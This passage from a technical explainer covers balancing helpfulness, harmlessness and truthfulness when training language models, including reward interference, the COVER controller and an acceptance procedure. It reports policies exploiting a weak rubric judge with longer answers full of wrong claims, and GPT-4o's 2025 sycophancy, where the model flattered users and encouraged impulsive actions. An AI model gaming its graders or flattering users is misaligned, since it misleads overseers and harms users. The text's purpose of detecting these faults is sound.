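4. Normalize each reward as GDPO does, and add the results using the same weights.
5. Update both adapters, then repeat with other weights.

Training starts with equal weights and gradually includes more extreme ones. Afterwards, anyone running the model can choose a mixture without further training.

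LambdaMix therefore adds the rewards in every update, but leaves the choice of weights open until later. Each update still ranks answers by a weighted sum of rescaled scores, so no setting would favour migraine answer B.

Karouzos and Aletras tested methods at eleven settings, from all the weight on harmlessness to all the weight on helpfulness, in steps of 0.1. They measured *hypervolume*, which is the area covered by the possible score pairs that at least one setting matches or beats. A higher hypervolume is better. They also measured the range of average scores that a user could reach by changing the weights. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

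| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Averaged specialists | 0.743 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| PRISM | 0.696 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Untrained | 0.685 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, compared with 5.04 and 7.75 for a policy trained only for that balance with GDPO. LambdaMix needed one training run and 32,000 sampled answers to cover every setting, while five fixed policies needed 160,000 answers. On Olmo 3 7B, however, a method that routes between separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix (0.784 versus 0.763).

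PRISM hardly responded to changes in its weights in this test. Average helpfulness fell in seven of the ten steps that raised the weight on it. PRISM's developers had found that the weights worked as intended, but they tried only three settings, on a tool-calling task. Karouzos and Aletras used their own implementation, which may have suited PRISM less well than the original, so the disagreement is unresolved.

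Separate adapters alone weren't enough to make LambdaMix adjustable. The helpfulness range shrank from 1.93 to 0.12 when the researchers varied the adapter mixture but kept the reward weights equal, and to 0.14 when they varied the reward weights but kept the mixture equal. Training has to link each mixture to its own reward weights, or all the mixtures end up behaving alike.

The weights also control average scores better than the scores of individual answers. When asked about manipulative marketing techniques, the model declined with all the weight on harmlessness and described a pricing trick with all the weight on helpfulness. But the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 with all the weight on harmlessness to 5.8 at equal weights, then rose to 7.8 when harmlessness had no weight.

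### Who sets the mixture

The trade-off remains even if the weights are chosen after training. Someone still has to decide how much harmlessness to give up for helpfulness, but the decision could now be made by the developer, a company that uses the model, or the person asking the question.

Rame and colleagues see choosing the weights after training as an advantage. Engineers who fix the weights beforehand decide for everyone, and users can't easily see what they chose. Choosing afterwards also lets people compare real answers at several settings, which Roijers and colleagues found easier than judging hypothetical trade-offs.

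The case for user control is strongest for matters of taste, such as the length of an explanation, and weaker for harmlessness, because other people may be harmed. Someone who wants to know what dose would endanger a colleague, for example, would choose the lowest harmlessness setting. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge this risk and recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs and restricting those settings where necessary.

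Having software choose the weights has problems too. PRISM's developers set them by hand and leave open how to adapt them to different prompts or users. A system that chose weights based on the prompt would have to detect that the migraine question raises a safety issue, and Llama 2's tags and LLM-jp-4's sorting by source could both miss it.

Testing every setting also takes much more work as rewards are added. With weights in steps of 0.1, two rewards have 11 possible settings and three have 66. LambdaMix's experiments used two rewards and PRISM's used at most three. For the migraine service, the designer could fix the weight on harmlessness, let users adjust only the style and level of detail, and keep a gate against dangerous doses outside the mixture so that no setting can turn it off.

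## Checking each quality during and after training

The total reward can rise during training while one of the qualities gets worse, however the designer combines the rewards. Researchers call this *interference*. Existing scores can give some warning of it, but the designer can only tell whether it has happened by testing each quality separately.

### The covariance law

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) derive a rule for predicting the effect of one small update. Sample several answers to a prompt from the current policy, and score each one on a single quality and on the combined reward. If the answers with higher combined rewards tend to be better on that quality, the update will improve it. If they tend to be worse, the quality will decline. As a formula,

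change in a quality ≈ η × covariance of that quality with the combined reward

where η is the size of the step. The *covariance* for one prompt is the average of (quality − its mean) × (reward − its mean) over the policy's answers. With many prompts, the formula uses the average of their covariances.

The rule follows from the drift penalty. With this penalty, the best small step multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(η × reward), so an answer gains or loses probability roughly in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the average.

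The table gives the covariances for the migraine question when the policy gives all four answers equally often.

| Combined reward | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three scores | +0.0008 | −0.0067 | +0.0075 |
| Product | −0.0144 | +0.0055 | +0.0094 |
| Gate (truthfulness and harmlessness at least 0.5) | +0.0031 | −0.0169 | +0.0163 |

With the mean as the reward, the first step only moves probability from the answer that gives a dangerous dose to the refusal, which is slightly more truthful, much less helpful and much safer.

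The product ranks B first, but its first step lowers truthfulness because A also gains probability, while C and D, the two most truthful answers, lose it. The gate avoids this by giving A no reward, but it lowers helpfulness because A and D are the most helpful answers.

These signs can change as the policy changes. If we repeat the product's step with η = 1, average truthfulness falls from 0.725 to about 0.63 after 13 steps, then recovers to 0.69 by step 50 as B displaces the other answers. A designer who stopped at step 13 would have a policy that gives the persuasive falsehood about as often as before training.

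For a weighted sum, we can also see which channels cause a decline. Helpfulness has a variance of 0.107, which raises it, but its covariances with truthfulness (−0.053) and harmlessness (−0.074) lower it. The three add up to −0.020, and a third of that is the −0.0067 in the table. Raising the weight on helpfulness above about 0.37, and splitting the rest equally, would improve helpfulness but reduce truthfulness. Only weights within about a thousandth of 0.339, 0.370 and 0.291 would improve all three, and the gains would be close to zero because those weights give the four answers nearly the same total.

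The law applies to the scores the judge gives, so judge errors affect it. An error in a truthfulness score also enters the combined reward, so the two vary together even when real truthfulness doesn't change. If the combined reward is the mean of the scores, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would add about 0.0008 to the measured covariance for truthfulness, doubling it. A designer can avoid this by measuring the covariance between the training reward and a second judge's scores.

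### Where interference appeared

Lu and Jiang tested nine established ways of combining objectives. Five work on the rewards and four on the gradients, which are the parameter changes that each reward would produce alone. GDPO was not among the nine. They ran all nine on models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, and trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with only one or two.

The main test used competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. The policy earned one reward for a correct answer, another for a clear step-by-step layout, and a third for an answer shorter than the average so far. The researchers counted a run as showing interference if one reward fell from its peak by more than its usual noise and by more than 15% of its range, while another improved.

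Interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs, which covered three small models and ten methods (the nine plus one of the researchers' own). Accuracy was the quality that declined in all 19. Eighteen of these runs used the Qwen2.5 models, and the other used the fixed weighted sum on Qwen3-1.7B. When GRPO replaced a simpler update, interference occurred in 21 of 30 runs, 20 of them on the Qwen2.5 models.

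A control run suggests that combining the rewards caused most of the damage. When trained for accuracy alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 53.5% accuracy, 5.9 points below its peak. When trained on all three rewards, it ended at 35.9%, 14.1 points below its peak. The untrained model scored 2.0%, so someone who compared only the start and end of the joint run would have considered it a success.

Interference also appeared on other tasks and in larger models.

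| Model and task | Quality | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, short programs | Share that pass the tests | 0.565 | 0.424 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, news summaries | Coverage of the reference summary | 0.241 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ministral-8B, algebra | Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Accuracy | 0.31 | 0.80 |

In every decline, the answers were getting shorter. The programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the summaries from 44 tokens to about 4. The study is therefore strong evidence about rewards for brevity, but weaker evidence about conflicts like the one in the migraine question. It included a safety data set, but a toxicity classifier gave the untrained model 0.999 for harmlessness on it, which left almost no room for improvement. The score was also unlikely to fall, because the classifier detects abusive language rather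 than dangerous help.

Lu and Jiang avoided language-model judges because scoring errors would have added noise to the rewards. They scored every quality except harmlessness with simple rules. This makes the cause of the interference easier to identify, but some of the rules are crude. On one task, the "helpfulness" score was the word count, capped at 150.

A common check for conflict between two rewards is whether their gradients point in opposite directions. In the three small models where the researchers measured this, the gradients mostly didn't, even though two of those models showed interference.

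The sign of the covariance was a somewhat better warning of decline. On the task with the word count, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value. But accuracy in mathematics fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts, and the summaries' coverage collapsed with a negative covariance on only 2%.

Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the law covering only one small step. That is probably not the whole explanation, because if every step behaved as the law assumes, a covariance that stayed positive would mean steady improvement. Real updates are larger, and they change parameters that all prompts share, so learning to be brief on one problem can worsen the answer to another. A quality can therefore decline even when its covariance is positive, though a negative covariance is still a good reason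 to investigate.

The law also can't explain why Qwen3 models mostly escaped. A second theorem in the paper suggests that training is more likely to stall on a poor compromise when the policy rarely produces the best answer, or when updates for different tokens cancel out. The quantities in the theorem take too much computation to calculate for large models, so the researchers present the theorem as an explanation rather than a test that a designer could run.

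### COVER: raising a weight when a quality slips

Lu and Jiang turned the law into a controller called COVER. It keeps a running average of the covariance between each reward and the advantage, and compares it with a target:

shortfall = target − running average, or zero if the average is above the target

log(new weight) = log(old weight) + rate × shortfall

COVER can raise a weight but never lowers one. If every covariance meets its target, training continues with an ordinary weighted sum. COVER adds almost no computation because it uses scores that training has already produced.

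These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, averaged over three runs.

| Target for accuracy | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.859 | 189 |

The improvement from 0.358 to 0.435 requires the highest target and reduces conciseness somewhat. Accuracy's covariance normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached targets of 0.20 or more. With those targets, COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step, so it acted more like a schedule than a controller.

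The schedule may still matter. On an instruction-following task, the researchers compared COVER with weights fixed at the averages COVER had used. The model trained with COVER followed more of the instructions (0.714 against 0.676), but the model trained with fixed weights scored higher on the word-count measure of helpfulness (0.764 against 0.729). The schedule seems to have changed the trade-off without removing it.

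COVER worked best on gradual declines. It reduced the fall in the programs' pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but again lowered conciseness. It couldn't stop the collapse of the summaries. On Qwen2.5-7B, only a much lower target of 0.10 helped reliably, raising final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449.

A covariance also shrinks when a quality has little room left to improve. On the safety data, COVER raised the weight on harmlessness at every step until it reached about 70% of the total, although harmlessness was already 0.999. Raising the weight did no harm there, and it's a safer mistake than lowering it when harmlessness is nearly perfect. But on the migraine question, the same behaviour would favour refusals.

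### Interference with a language-model judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* covers the case Lu and Jiang left out. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three leading models from different companies, not used in training, then checked the results.

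Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both training judges' scores kept rising, so they provided no reason to stop the weak-judge runs. On HealthBench, which neither judge had influenced, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450.

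A strong judge didn't solve the problem, though. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubrics, it preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Their separate ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
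| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. Each setting had only one training run, and the panel may share some blind spots with the judges, but all three panel members agreed on the direction of each change.

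The researchers also propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the policy is to write those answers without the rubric. This *self-internalization gap* narrows as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric unprompted. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest rubric score.

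The gap can reveal that a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not that the criteria are wrong. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but by then the panel preferred the untrained policy to the trained one when judging without the rubric.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Interference can also affect released models. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

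OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and to how current the model's information was.

Before OpenAI released the new model, offline tests generally looked good, and so did A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The company put the favourable test results ahead of the testers' unease and launched the model.

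By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, adds details from current and former employees. Users in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the model validated users in over-the-top language and was too eager to keep them talking. The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to the report, but OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

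OpenAI described the new reward, the test results, the missing test, the testers' comments and the decision to launch as fact, but it was less certain about what caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the problem when combined with the others. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thought that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

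OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, sounded more certain. It said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that an internal review blamed the problem on giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But neither of OpenAI's posts reports retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would test the explanation directly. The explanation is plausible, especially since Williams had found that the answers people preferred in one data set were more sycophantic, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

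Under the covariance law, changes that each look harmless could do harm together. Suppose, in a made-up example, that candour, the opposite of sycophancy, has a covariance of +0.020 with the primary reward and −0.012 with each of two new rewards, and that all three rewards have equal weight in the total. Adding either new reward alone leaves candour's covariance with the total at +0.008, so candour still improves. Adding both brings it to −0.004, and candour declines. Testing each new reward by itself would miss the problem, and so would testing the combination without measuring candour.

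OpenAI later scored answers separately for sycophancy and used that score as a reward in training GPT-5, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that replaced it. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The real-use figures are more persuasive because a policy can learn the habits of the grader that rewards it. If the same grader also produced the real-use figures, they have the same weakness.

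### An acceptance procedure

A designer can use these cases to decide what to check before replacing one policy with another.

1. **Set the limits before training.** For each quality, write down the lowest acceptable result and the largest acceptable fall from the current policy. Check that the test is large enough to detect such a fall. If the share of safe answers drops from 99% to 98%, a test with 1,000 answers from each policy can't reliably distinguish this from chance, since the difference is only about 1.8 standard errors. With 5,000 answers from each, it is about 4.

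2. **Report every quality separately, and break it down by kind of prompt.** OpenAI found that its faster GPT-5 model did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with illicit acts but significantly worse on threatening hate speech. An overall safety score could have hidden the decline. A single quality may also need more than one measure. The same model's share of false claims was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, while its share of answers with at least one major error was 44% lower. For the migraine service, the second kind of figure matters more, because a wrong dose is just as dangerous in an answer with 20 true statements.

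3. **Use a judge that took no part in training.** *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a simple schedule. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both score the policy's answers to prompts unlike those in training. If one judge is always a little harsher, its curve is lower by a constant amount. The warning sign is that the curves move apart. A designer should draw such a pair of curves for each channel, since a growing gap on truthfulness could disappear in an average. Curves that stay together don't prove that all is well, because both judges may reward the same fault.

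4. **Have people check a sample.** Yuan and colleagues had three to five reviewers compare each pair of answers, in random order and without knowing which model wrote them. Because the reviewers judged without OpenAI's safety policy, their ratings could also reveal faults in it. People should look closely at cases where they disagree with the judge, because either side can be wrong. When OpenAI compared its factuality grader with human checkers, they agreed on 75% of claims, and a review of the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch more real errors. In tests of GPT-5.5, a later model, OpenAI traced one odd safety score to requests for translations of offensive text, which its rules allow.

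5. **Measure helpfulness among safe answers, and always report the share of safe answers next to it.** Yuan and colleagues leave unsafe answers out of their helpfulness average so that a detailed but dangerous answer can't raise it. The average can still mislead if it appears alone. Suppose a policy gives 80 full, safe answers that score 4 for helpfulness and 20 refusals that score 1, for an average of 3.4. After training, it answers the 20 refused requests dangerously. The average among safe answers rises to 4.0, although no safe answer has improved, while the safe share falls from 100% to 80%. It's also worth recording how often the policy refuses and how severe its unsafe answers are. Yuan and colleagues also asked reviewers which answer struck the better balance between helping and avoiding harm, which can inform a decision but shouldn't replace the separate figures.

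6. **Let testers block a release.** Fixed tests cover only the qualities that someone thought to measure. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems like deception or personality, even on the basis of qualitative evidence and when A/B tests look good. A designer who adopts this rule should turn each well-founded objection into a new test, as OpenAI did with sycophancy.

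7. **Retest every quality whenever a signal changes.** This includes a new reward, weight, judge version or normalization rule. Before training, the designer can score stored answers with the new signal and calculate its covariance with each quality, including those that have no reward. After training, the tests should run on the final policy with all the changes combined. Prompts from real use help here. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. This method can't show how a whole conversation with the new model would develop, because the earlier replies come from the old one. For a fault like sycophancy, which can build up over many turns, the designer also needs complete conversations with the new policy.
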